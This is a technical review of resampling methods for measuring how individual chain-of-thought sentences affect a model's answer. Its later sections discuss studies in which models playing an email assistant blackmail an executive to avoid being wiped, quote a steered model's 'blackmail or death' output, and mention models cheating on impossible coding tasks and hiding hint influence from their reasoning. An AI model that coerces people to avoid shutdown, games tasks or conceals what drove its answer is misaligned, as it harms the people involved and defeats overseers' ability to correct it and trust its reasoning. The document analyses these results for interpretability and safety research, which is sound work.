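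In the example, the unfiltered measure underestimates the importance of a sentence that the model tends to repeat. If restatements lead to the same answers as the original, including them can only bring the two distributions closer together, apart from sampling noise. Bogdan and colleagues suggest in an appendix that the measure may instead overestimate the importance of such sentences.

The method compares meanings using a small embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers. Two sentences count as different if their cosine similarity is below 0.8, the median similarity between originals and their replacements in the data, so about half of the replacements count as different and pass the filter. Sentences that differ only in a number probably get high similarity scores. If so, the filter would treat "6 × 65536 = 393216" and the same line with a wrong product as equivalent,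 and would discard the replacements that matter most for a calculation.

### How many bits does 66666 in base 16 need?

Bogdan and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about how many bits (binary digits) the base-16 number 66666 has. The correct answer is 19. Five base-16 digits at four bits each suggest 5 × 4 = 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary, and its leading zero doesn't count.

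The model reached an answer of 20 bits in sentence 8 of its trace and repeated it in sentence 11. In sentence 12, it proposed checking the result by converting the number or looking for leading zeros. In sentence 13, it suggested calculating the number's decimal value and finding how many bits that value needs. It then worked out the value, 419,430, and noted that this lies between 2¹⁸ (262,144) and 2¹⁹ (524,288), which means 19 bits. This conflicted with its earlier answer, so the model repeated the arithmetic and went back and forth about leading zeros for another thirty sentences. From then on, every rollout was correct.

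Rollout accuracy fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13. Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote in place of sentence 13. Two led to the right answer. One of these proposed converting the number to decimal, and the other proposed converting it step by step. Of the three that led to wrong answers, two began converting individual digits to binary, and one only said that the model should think about the conversion.

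Forced answers don't reveal the importance of sentence 13, as is the case with other plans, because the only result in the trace at that point is still 20. Resampling lets the model carry out the plan, so the effect shows up at the sentence where the model made the choice.

Resampling can also miss sentences that the answer depends on, because a high score marks a point where the trace could have gone another way. Once the model has decided to convert the number, most continuations will probably do the same arithmetic, so no single line of it changes the distribution much. Each line then gets a low score, even though the answer depends on the arithmetic.

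### Sampling error and cost

With 100 rollouts, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 7 points. Filtering increases the error because it discards rollouts. In the invented example, 40 of the 100 would remain, and the standard error of the 30% figure would rise from 4.6 to 7.2 points. With 10 remaining, it would be over 14 points. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable at around 10 rollouts.

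The KL divergence can't be negative, so noise biases it upward and makes unimportant sentences look slightly important. If a sentence has no effect and the true accuracy is 50%, two sets of 100 rollouts will give an average divergence of about 0.01. If filtering leaves only 10 rollouts in one set, the average rises to about 0.055.

Answers that appear in only one set are a bigger problem. They can make the divergence infinite, and wrong answers to mathematics questions can take many forms. Suppose one wrong answer appears in 5 of 100 rollouts without the sentence and in none of those with it. If the analyst replaces the zero with 1 in 100, that answer contributes 0.08 to the divergence. If the analyst uses 1 in 10,000 instead, it contributes 0.31, more than half the total importance of the sentence in the earlier example. Grouping all the wrong answers together avoids most of this problem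 but hides any shift from one wrong answer to another.

The method also takes a lot of compute. The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as those that start before the next, so each position needs only one set of 100. The average trace in the study had 144 sentences, so it still needs 14,400 rollouts. The traces averaged 4,208 tokens, so if a typical continuation is half that length, analysing one trace takes about 30 million tokens. Doubling the length of the trace roughly quadruples the number of tokens, since there are twice as many positions and each continuation is twice as long.

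Working token by token costs more still. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, ran 64 rollouts at each token position for seven models and 230 mathematics problems. This took 4,047 hours on A100 graphics processors, or about two and a half hours per trace, even though the largest model had only 8 billion parameters. They were looking for cliff tokens, where the probability of a correct answer drops by more than

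0.1 + 1.645 × (standard error of the drop).

The second term allows for sampling noise, but a token with no effect can still cross the threshold by chance. At a true accuracy of 50%, this would happen about once in every 360 tokens, so some of the cliffs in long traces are probably false. Ko and colleagues did confirm the overall effect with new rollouts. For Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers to one set of school mathematics problems, 60% of rollouts from just before the first cliff token were correct, compared with 23% from just after it. Of the traces that contained a cliff, 32% still ended in the right answer.

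Pooling rollouts from neighbouring positions can reduce the number of samples needed. *Forking Fast* finds the sharp changes first and then averages within the stretches between them. With resampling at every fourth token, pooling made 30 samples about as informative as 100. But at the largest forks, where precision matters most, the pooled estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones, and resampling only every 16 tokens or more effectively missed the forks.

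### Plans, doubts and calculations

Bogdan and colleagues used a language model to sort the sentences in their traces by function. Sentences that planned the next steps and those that expressed doubt or backtracked had the highest counterfactual importance on average. Recalled facts scored lower, as did calculations, which made up about a third of all sentences, though calculations had ranked first when importance was measured with forced answers. Planning and backtracking sentences also scored higher on their attention measures.

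These results come from a small sample. The experiments used one 14-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and ten problems from the MATH benchmark, with one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The problems were chosen from a pool of 1,000 because the model solved them between 25% and 75% of the time. A plan is more likely to matter on such a problem than on one the model always gets right. An 8-billion-parameter model gave similar results, but it was tested on the same ten problems.

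The filter may also have affected the ranking. Resampled plans and expressions of doubt often differed in meaning from the original sentence, but resampled calculations were usually similar to it. The scores for calculations therefore rest on fewer rollouts, and the extra noise should have inflated them, which makes the finding more convincing. However, the filter may have discarded calculations with wrong numbers, which would make calculations look less important than they are. Checking the numbers separately from the wording would show which effect is larger.

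A calculation can also score low because the model redoes it later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency of removed content to return, which they call resilience.

### The effect of one sentence on another

The same rollouts can show how a sentence influences later sentences as well as the answer. For an earlier sentence S and a later sentence F, Bogdan and colleagues define

importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced by a different sentence).

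F counts as appearing if any sentence in the new continuation is similar enough to it, again using the 0.8 threshold. The value is positive if S makes F more likely and negative if S makes it less likely.

Two examples come from a problem that asks how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. A plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence, "Starting with the 4's", by 39 percentage points. The model eventually got 187 − 98 = 89. It then wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference", which raised by 32 percentage points the probability that it would go through its steps again.

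Near the end, the model decided to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place, which it had already counted correctly. This decision raised the probability of the sentence stating its final answer by 41 points, but the answer was wrong. The model had counted 48 fours in the units place when there are 49, so the difference should have been 90.

Smaller effects are hard to distinguish from noise. Bogdan and colleagues describe influences of 6 to 12 points on one sentence as sizeable, but with 100 rollouts per condition, or fewer after filtering, the standard error can be 7 points or more.

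The measure also combines direct and indirect effects. If a plan leads to a calculation and the calculation leads to a check, the check counts towards the plan's effect. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) criticises resampling for this lack of locality and for the computation it requires. Its other objection, that resampling does not attribute effects to pairs of units, overlooks the sentence-to-sentence measure. The criticism about locality is fair when the aim is to trace the logical links between two sentences, but indirect effects belong in the total when the aim is to find out whether a sentence changed the course of a trace.

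### Measuring importance as advantage

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, use a measure from reinforcement learning called advantage. Let V be the probability that a rollout from just before a step ends in a particular answer, and Q the probability from just after it. Then

advantage = Q − V.

The answer of interest can be the correct one or the one the original trace reached. They mostly use the second, which they call self-advantage.

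Unlike the KL divergence, advantage has a sign, and it ignores shifts between answers that are not of interest. The main difference from counterfactual importance is that V includes rollouts in which the model writes the same step again. In the invented example, V is 60% and Q is 80%, so the advantage is 20 points, although replacing the sentence with a different one lowers accuracy by 50 points. Du and colleagues prove that the two differences are related by

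difference from other steps = advantage / (1 − π),

where π is the probability that the model writes that step. Here π is 0.6, and 20 / 0.4 = 50. They did not measure the left-hand side in their experiments because it is hard to decide when two differently worded steps are the same.

Advantage can therefore be zero for a step that the answer needs. Du and colleagues give the example of a strong model evaluating a logical expression. If the model reaches the right answer from any point in the trace, working out one part of the expression has zero advantage, even though a different step there might have led to a wrong answer. They argue that zero is correct because the step didn't make the outcome any more predictable. This is reasonable for finding turning points, but less helpful for deciding whether an answer depends on its trace, because a model that always does the necessary work will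 have no turning points in its traces.

The same distinction affects one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. In Qwen3-1.7B, 24% of responses were likely to be correct from the first step onward with reasoning mode off, and 61% with it on. They take this to mean that reasoning mode leads to more problems being effectively solved before the response begins. But their rollouts include all the reasoning after the first step, so a model that reliably works out the answer would get the same result as one that knew it from the start. Forcing the model to answer at the first step would distinguish the two cases.

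To find steps with a real effect, the researchers ran 50 rollouts from each position and looked for lasting jumps of more than 10 percentage points, pooling the rollouts on either side of a jump. Without pooling, 50 rollouts can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points, and 100 rollouts about 20 points. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 392. When the researchers split their rollouts in half, at least 97% of the steps found in one half held up in the other, compared with 10% to 36% when they tested each step separately. But pooling assumes that the probability stays flat between jumps. In simulations where it rose gradually over five steps, the method wrongly attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

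Only about 2% of Qwen3-1.7B's steps were consequential, meaning they caused such a jump, with its reasoning mode off, and about 0.5% with it on. In correct responses with reasoning on, calculations and expressions of doubt were most often consequential. This supports what Bogdan and colleagues found about backtracking but not their low ranking of calculations. The studies used different models, measures and ways of dividing the trace, so they don't settle whether calculations matter less in general.

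Du and colleagues also tested Qwen3-1.7B on 100 personal disputes in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a hint that an expert disagreed. The hint reduced the share of responses with at least one consequential step from 58% to 15%, because it made the answer predictable from the start. That could mean that the model ignored its trace, or that it would have argued for the hinted answer in almost any trace it wrote. Resampling under the same prompt can't distinguish these possibilities.

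### Can readers tell which steps matter?

A sentence's measured importance is often hard to guess from the text. In the base-16 trace, a reader might well choose sentence 12 as the most important because it mentions both conversion and leading zeros, but the accuracy of the rollouts didn't rise until sentence 13. In a summary of their work, Bogdan and Macar say that people reading a trace will often miss its most important sentences. Du and colleagues give an example from a geometry problem where the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. Its suggestion to recheck the problem setup had no effect, but its suggestion to recheck the coordinates of one point raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%.

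They tested this more systematically by having language models judge the steps, given the question, the correct answer and the whole response. The score combines the share of consequential steps a judge finds with the share of its choices that are right. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Because the measured labels are noisy, even a judge that knew the true advantages exactly would score only about 0.6. The best judge without special training, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065.

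Training models on measured examples helped mostly on responses with wrong answers, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, compared with 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with correct answers. Of the 0.5% of steps they ranked highest, more than half were consequential in wrong responses, compared with 8% to 16% in correct responses. Some of their success on wrong responses may come from an easy pattern, since the step that states the answer was often consequential.

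The judges had at most 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better. But a judge of any size lacks some relevant information, because a step's importance depends on what the model would otherwise have written, and a single trace doesn't show that.

People did poorly on a related test. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 participants traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B on school mathematics problems. For each of 50 target sentences, participants chose which of four earlier sentences would change the target if it were missing. They also saw what the model would write instead. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was still right only about 40% of the time.

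In one question, the target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", not the one that gave the distance. When the researchers removed the "Hmm" sentence, the model began by considering what to find first. It could still have mentioned the distance a sentence later, and the models solved all these problems anyway. The test therefore shows that people are bad at predicting how deleting a sentence changes a later one, but it doesn't measure how well they can identify the sentences that change an answer.

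*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* found that probes on a model's activations could distinguish important steps from removable ones, even before the model had written the steps that followed. The text alone was a poor guide. The study defined the important steps as those that together were enough to produce the answer after the others were deleted. A routine calculation can meet that definition and still have no advantage, so the probes may not be detecting the turning points that resampling finds.

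## Removing an idea that the model keeps restating

When an experimenter resamples from just before a sentence, the model may write something else there and return to the same idea a few sentences later. Those rollouts tend to end the same way as rollouts that keep the sentence. Counterfactual importance still counts them as rollouts without the sentence, because its filter checks only the original position. It therefore understates the role of any idea that the model keeps restating.

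The error can be large. In an invented example, a trace contains a plan to blackmail someone, and 90% of rollouts from just after the plan end in blackmail. The experimenter replaces the plan with a sentence that means something else and generates 100 new rollouts. In 80 of them the model comes up with the plan again, and 90% of those end in blackmail. In the other 20 the plan never returns, and only 10% end in blackmail. Overall, 74% of the new rollouts end in blackmail, which gives a counterfactual importance of 0.10. Using only the 20 rollouts without the plan gives 1.76.

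### Resampling until the idea is gone

Macar and colleagues remove an idea by resampling repeatedly. For a target sentence S, they proceed as follows:

1. Cut the trace just before S and let the model write a new continuation.
2. Find the sentence in the continuation whose embedding is most similar to that of S.
3. If the similarity is above a threshold (the median in their data), cut the trace just before that sentence and let the model continue from there.
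4. Repeat until a continuation contains no sentence above the threshold, or until a maximum number of rounds.

The resilience of S is the number of rounds in which its content reappeared. For example, a model might propose using an affair as leverage in sentence 20, return to the idea in sentence 26 after one resample and in sentence 41 after a second, and not return to it after a third. The resilience of sentence 20 is then 2.

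A sentence can score high through accidental matches, even if the model isn't restoring an idea. The search covers everything the model writes afterwards, so a sentence near the start of a trace has more chances of a match than one near the end. If each later sentence had a 1% chance of resembling S by accident, the chance of at least one match would be 18% with 20 sentences left and 63% with 100. Stock phrases would match even more often. A fair comparison between kinds of sentence therefore needs sentences from similar positions.

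The procedure also jumps to the closest match, which may not be the first. If the model restates the idea twice in one continuation, the earlier restatement can stay in the text that the experimenter keeps. The second measure, counterfactual++ importance, excludes such cases because it uses only rollouts in which nothing from S's position onward resembles S:

importance++ = D( p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ).

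Here i is the position of S, Tⱼ is the sentence the model writes at position j, A′ is the answer in the rollouts without the idea, and A is the answer when S stays in place. Ordinary counterfactual importance has the same form but applies the condition only at position i.

### Do models blackmail because they write about survival?

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that handles email at a fictional company. The emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5 p.m., seven minutes after the session begins. Many models threaten to expose the affair unless Johnson cancels the wipe, and their traces often contain sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take that sentence as the reason for the threat.

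The researchers used four open-weight reasoning models: a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qwen3-235B, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they collected 20 traces that led to blackmail and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A language model sorted the responses into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and labelled each sentence in the traces by its function.

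Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan or identified leverage over Johnson scored higher on both measures. The importance ranking depends on using counterfactual++ importance. With ordinary counterfactual importance, all the categories had similar scores, and Macar and colleagues say those scores could not support any claim about which sentences drive blackmail.

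If half the rollouts ended in blackmail, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 would correspond to a change of 2 to 4 percentage points. With two sets of 100 rollouts, sampling noise alone would usually produce a larger divergence, about 0.01, or about 0.05 if the outcomes were spread evenly over all six types. The published values could arise if the researchers pooled many rollouts before comparing them, or if nearly every rollout ended the same way. In the second case, blackmail was almost certain with or without the sentence, and few sentences could have changed that.

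The low score is more convincing because the labelling instructions put any plan that emphasised survival in the self-preservation category, which should have raised that category's score if plans matter. An insertion test by Macar and colleagues also supports the low score. The blackmail rate barely changed when they added self-preservation sentences, whether the sentences came from resampling or from elsewhere. This test is weaker evidence than the removal test, though, if the blackmail rate was already too high to rise much.

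### Why planning sentences may score too high

Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision to blackmail comes from recognising leverage and forming plans. The filter may exaggerate the importance of the plans. A trace already heading towards blackmail is more likely to state a plan later, so keeping only the traces without a plan partly selects traces that would not have ended in blackmail anyway.

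In an extreme hypothetical case, a planning sentence has no effect, and 80% of rollouts end in blackmail with or without it. Every trace that ends in blackmail states a plan at some point, because the model has to work out what to put in the email. Half of the other traces consider such a plan and reject it. Out of 100 rollouts, only 10 never mention a plan, and none of them ends in blackmail. The sentence would have a counterfactual++ importance of 1.61 even though its true effect is zero. The score of a self-preservation sentence would be much less inflated, because a trace can easily reach blackmail without a statement about survival.

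How far this applies depends on how the researchers obtained the rollouts without the idea. The experiment is a real intervention if they go back to each restatement, make the model write something else there, and discard no traces. The results then show what the model does when it can't state the idea. If the researchers instead generate complete rollouts and keep only those that never state the idea, the results combine the effect of leaving the idea out with the effect of whatever led the model to leave it out.

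The resilience procedure mostly resembles the intervention, but it stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the formula leaves out any trace where the idea was still returning at that point. If the idea is a plan to commit blackmail, the excluded traces are probably the ones most likely to end in blackmail. Reporting the outcomes of all traces, including those that reached the limit, would show how much the exclusion matters.

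Even without this bias, we would expect a large effect for plans, because a sentence that proposes emailing Johnson to threaten him leads almost directly to the email itself. Removing every such sentence can show that the model needs to state its plan before acting on it, but not why it chose that plan.

### The sentence and the motive

Macar and colleagues state in their abstract that self-preservation sentences "are not a meaningful driver of blackmail". The models could still have been trying to avoid the shutdown. When the experimenter removes "My primary goal is survival", the prompt still contains the emails announcing the wipe and an instruction to consider, before choosing a strategy, what the situation implies "for your ability to continue pursuing your goals".

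The threat can also influence the model through other sentences in the trace. The researchers label a sentence about the board decommissioning the AI at 5 p.m. as urgency, and one noting that only Johnson can stop the wipe as situation assessment. A plan to make Johnson cancel the wipe already implies that the wipe should be prevented. All of these sentences can remain after the one stating the aim is removed.

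For the same reason, the results don't establish Macar and colleagues' suggestion that self-preservation sentences are rationalisations written after the decision. If the prompt already supplies the reason given in such a sentence, a model could reach the same decision without the sentence, even if it normally writes it before deciding.

To test the motive, an experimenter has to change the prompt. *Propensity Inference* (2026) separately varies whether the AI faces a threat to its continued operation, whether the system prompt gives it a goal, and whether that goal conflicts with what people want. With this design, an experimenter can estimate the effect of the threat itself, which isn't possible by resampling under a fixed prompt.

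The prompt can change how often models resort to coercion. In *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, Hryszko (2026) changed how the system prompt framed the relationship between the AI and people, but kept the AI's goals and instructions the same. Coercive outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The reduction was only 7.4 points when the model had no scratchpad to reason in, which suggests that much of the effect depended on a written trace or the extra computation that comes with one. The experiment kept the shutdown threat, so it doesn't show how much of the coercion the threat caused.

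Earlier results that Hryszko discusses support different explanations. The 2025 Anthropic study found that models still blackmailed when the replacement AI had the same goals, which suggests that a threat to the model itself can be enough to cause blackmail. But self-preservation can't easily explain Gomez's 2025 finding that two models used sensitive information coercively without a goal conflict or an imminent threat to their autonomy.

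A cause inside the network may affect a model's behavior without appearing in any sentence that an experimenter could remove. In Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers strengthened or weakened activation patterns they had linked to particular emotions. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios. Strengthening the pattern linked to desperation raised that rate, and strengthening the one linked to calm lowered it.

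When the researchers steered the model's activations away from calm, one response included "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH. I CHOOSE BLACKMAIL." The steering had produced both the statement and the blackmail, so deleting the statement might not have prevented the blackmail. On impossible programming tasks, strengthening the desperation pattern made the model cheat more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. Anthropic tested a different model from those that Macar and colleagues studied, and a pattern linked to desperation is not the same as an aim to survive. Still, the results show that an internal state can drive behaviour without being stated in the trace.

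Macar and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion than in their abstract. They call the result a null finding and say it is not definitive evidence about self-preservation in current models, because they examined only the text, not the models' internal representations. They still find it suggestive, arguing that a model dealing with a complicated situation has to write down its goals and conclusions because the computation is too long for one pass through its layers. This argument is stronger for the plan, which combines facts from several emails, than for the aim of avoiding a wipe, which the prompt nearly supplies.

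They also describe the work as a proof of concept based on particular prompts. An informal follow-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, repeats a different one of their experiments in smaller models, so it does not test the blackmail result.

### On-policy and off-policy edits compared

Macar and colleagues also tested whether inserting a sentence into a trace could discourage harmful behaviour in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, proposed a pause, questioned the approach, raised an ethical concern, asked about consequences or suggested an alternative. The researchers inserted them at the five positions with the highest counterfactual importance in each trace, and inserting them at random positions gave similar results.

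The off-policy edits included handwritten sentences, sentences from other models' traces, and sentences the same model had written in a different context. For the on-policy edits, the researchers resampled at the chosen position and kept the candidates with the intended meaning.

Most off-policy sentences barely changed the rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour entirely. The difference in effect was far smaller in the text around the insertion, which the researchers classified using 128 characters on either side.

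| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged only | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Handwritten** | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 78.5% |
| **Another model** | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 70.5% |
| **Same model, other context** | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 77.8% |
| **Resampled** | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only 2.7 percentage points more often than handwritten ones. Models acknowledged resampled sentences without changing the plan about twice as often as handwritten ones, which is a clearer difference.

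In a 2026 presentation, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy edits have weak effects because unfamiliar text triggers error correction, and the model ignores or overwrites it as "not me" or "not relevant". Ignoring can account for only about a quarter of the insertions in the blackmail scenario, since handwritten sentences changed the plan in nearly two-thirds of cases. The model may have changed course briefly and then returned to blackmail, but 128 characters, a sentence or two, is too short to show that.

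A change of plan can also go in the wrong direction. In one trace, the model was considering Johnson's passcode when the researchers inserted "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The model then moved toward using the affair against him. This counted as a change of plan, even though the insertion was meant to discourage harm. If changes in both directions are common, they will partly cancel out in the final outcomes.

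The local labels are also noisy. Two of the published examples have the same preceding text and the same resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", and differ only in the sampled continuation. In one, the model moved on to another email, and the label is "no effect". In the other, it began considering a message to the board about strategic risks, and the label is "plan shift".

### Does a resampled sentence carry more than its label?

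The possible continuations depend only on the text before them, so a resampled sentence would have the same effect if someone typed it by hand at the same position. The advantage of resampled sentences must therefore come from what they say and how well they fit the surrounding text.

The published examples show how much an inserted sentence's fit with the surrounding text can matter. In one, the researchers inserted the handwritten question "What are the potential consequences of this action?" just after the model said it would list the emails in order. The model took the question seriously but applied it to sorting the inbox, considering what would happen if it misjudged an email's urgency. By contrast, "However, that's speculative" followed an idea about getting Johnson's passcode through the woman he was seeing, and cast doubt on that specific idea.

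Resampled sentences may also contain more than the property the researchers wanted. Their filter only requires a candidate to be close enough in meaning to a target, such as an ethical concern. A sentence like "That would be wrong, so I'll just write a farewell email" might pass, and it would prevent blackmail mainly because of its second half. The model is also more likely to produce an ethical objection in traces where it was already close to abandoning blackmail. If the resampled sentences came more often from such traces, that would also make their effects look larger.

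Macar and colleagues also had an AI agent construct sentences using the model's token probabilities, so that it could favour text the model was likely to write. These sentences still had less effect than resampled ones. The researchers infer that matching the model's distribution matters more than the raw probability of the tokens. But probability is the natural measure of whether an edit is on-policy, so if fairly probable sentences still have little effect, the content of the resampled sentences probably explains part of their advantage. The agent's sentences may also still have been much less probable than the resampled ones.

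A better comparison would hold the content fixed and change only the wording. An experimenter could take the resampled sentences that prevented blackmail, have another model reword them without dropping any detail, and insert the new versions in the same places. If the reworded sentences still prevented blackmail, the content would be responsible, and if they didn't, the model would be responding to the unfamiliar wording.

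On mathematics problems, the local comparison partly reverses. Handwritten sentences changed the model's immediate approach in 64.7% of cases, compared with 55.1% for resampled sentences. They had no effect in 9.2% of cases, compared with 32.3% for resampled sentences. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. This fits the examples above, since a suggestion to check the last step makes sense almost anywhere in a calculation, while the model can apply a general question about consequences to the wrong action.

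Off-policy text can have a strong effect when it is specific. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) inserted a standard sentence into the traces of agents choosing moves on a grid. The sentence told the agent to double-check and then named the agent's second most probable action as the correct move. When the experimenters forced an immediate choice, the agent switched to the named action whenever it had given the eventual action a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the agent switched 62.5% of the time.

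Forcing an immediate choice gave the agent no chance to reconsider, so these rates may overstate the effect on a finished trace. But the hints that Hao and colleagues planted also came from outside the model, and they changed most models' answers even though the models went on to finish their reasoning. The off-policy sentences inserted in the blackmail scenario may therefore have had weak effects as much because they were vague as because they were unfamiliar. Experiments that insert a specific false step, such as a wrong number in a calculation, avoid this vagueness.

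## Moving a trace into a prompt without the hint

A hint in the prompt can change a model's answer even when the trace never mentions it. If the hint stays in the prompt while an experimenter edits the trace, it can still affect the answer directly, so the edits can't fully show whether its influence went through the trace or bypassed it. The experimenter can learn more by moving the trace to a prompt without the hint.

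### How often traces mention the hint

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models leave hints out of their reasoning traces. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary of their 2025 paper, they gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to wrong answers. When a hint appeared to have worked, Claude's traces mentioned it 25% of the time and R1's 39%.

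More recent figures are higher. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight reasoning models and collected 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. The traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement was least common for hints claiming that the model had given the same answer before (35.5%) and most common for hints that came from unauthorised access to the answer key (79.4%). R1's rate was 74.8%, almost double the earlier figure. Young's suggested explanations for the increase are more explicit hints, a possible update to the model, and a broader criterion for acknowledgement.

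The criterion makes a large difference. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in three ways.

| Scoring method | All hints | Hints citing an expert | DeepSeek-R1, all hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text patterns** | 74.4% | 96.8% | 91.6% |
| **Text patterns, then three language models** | 82.6% | 97.3% | 94.8% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4 as judge** | 69.7% | 53.9% | 74.8% |

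The text patterns detect any mention of the hint, while the Sonnet judge had to decide whether the trace relied on it, which can't be determined from the text alone. For hints citing an expert, the patterns counted 883 traces that the judge rejected, and the judge counted only two that the patterns missed.

Some of the switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young compared one run with the hint and one without, so a model that was unsure of its answer could have picked the hinted option by chance. In that case, there would have been no influence to acknowledge in the trace. *CRoS* (2026) still measures faithfulness by hint acknowledgement, but it reduces this problem by using open-ended questions, where a chance match is less likely.

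### Transplant resampling

Macar and colleagues tested whether silent traces carry a hint's influence. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and MMLU questions with hints such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", always favouring a wrong option. The model answered each question 100 times with the hint and 100 times without. The researchers kept 40 problems where the hint raised the rate of the hinted answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each one, they picked out by hand a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then did the following:

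1. Cut the trace after sentence i.
2. Attach the first i sentences to the same question without the hint, as the start of the model's own trace.
3. Sample 100 rollouts and record how often they end in the hinted answer.
4. Repeat for every sentence in the trace.

Since the new prompt contains no hint, any shift towards the hinted answer must come from the transplanted text. The method therefore tests the hint's effect on the answer through the trace, one prefix at a time.

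The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace, without a jump at any one sentence. In 28 of the problems that *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning* reanalysed, it rose from 30% with none of the trace to 99% with all of it. The final figure means little, because the answer usually appears in the trace by then and the model only has to repeat it. The earlier rise is more informative because it shows that the model, without seeing the hint, tended to build on the biased sentences instead of correcting them. Macar and colleagues also found that the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint, which suggests that the hint made it less likely to reconsider.

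However, some of the rise would have appeared without any hint. Suppose a model answers B on 30% of its runs on a question with no hint, and an experimenter keeps only the traces that end in B. Resampling from the start of each trace gives B 30% of the time, and resampling from the end gives B almost every time, so the curve has to rise in between. To isolate the hint's contribution, the experimenter would compare hinted and unhinted traces that end in B. Macar and colleagues had unhinted runs that could have provided this comparison.

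The follow-up was an informal replication in two smaller models. In a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, silent hinted traces from the 14B model raised the rate of the hinted answer from 30% to 93%. Correct traces written without a hint raised the rate of the correct answer from 33% to 91%. This comparison matters because the small model seems to have followed whatever reasoning it was given.

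The result is also limited to problems where the hint worked and traces that did not mention it. Hints fail to change a model's response more than 80% of the time, according to earlier work that Macar and colleagues cite. The follow-up also found that 47 entries in the published data cover only 38 different questions. Estimating the average mediated effect would require a random sample of hinted traces, including those in which the model rejected the hint.

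### A biased process or a rationalisation?

Macar and colleagues call their explanation "nudged reasoning". Writing a trace involves many small decisions, such as which fact to recall, how to present it and whether to backtrack, and the hint slightly biases each one. On this view, the reasoning is genuine but skewed. The rival view is that the model settles on the hinted answer when it reads the hint, then writes a justification. Macar and colleagues accept that their results partly fit this view too, since seeing the hinted answer encourages the model to argue for it. They support their own explanation by pointing to the high failure rate of hints. This is weak evidence about the selected problems, because a model could decide at the outset whether to accept a hint and rationalise only when it does.

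Transplanting a trace can't distinguish between the two views, because a good rationalisation would give the same result. A lawyer told which verdict to argue for can write a brief that gradually persuades a judge who wasn't told. The drop in how often "Wait" appears also fits both views, since a writer with a fixed conclusion has less reason to reconsider.

To separate them, an experimenter has to test the model with the hint still in the prompt. One test is to force an answer before the first sentence and after each later one. A model that has already settled on B will give B from the start, whereas a nudged model will become more likely to answer B as the arguments accumulate. To say that the written trace drives the answer, *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* similarly requires the model's commitment to follow the text rather than come before it in the internal states.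 Another test is to resample until the model writes an argument against B. If it then often switches away from B, the reasoning had some effect on the answer. A third is to put a trace written without the hint into the hinted prompt. If the model still answers B, the hint can produce that answer without the original trace.

In the personal disputes Du and colleagues studied, the drop in consequential steps under a hint also held in the 58 of 100 cases where the hint reversed the verdict. This result is compatible with early commitment but doesn't establish it.

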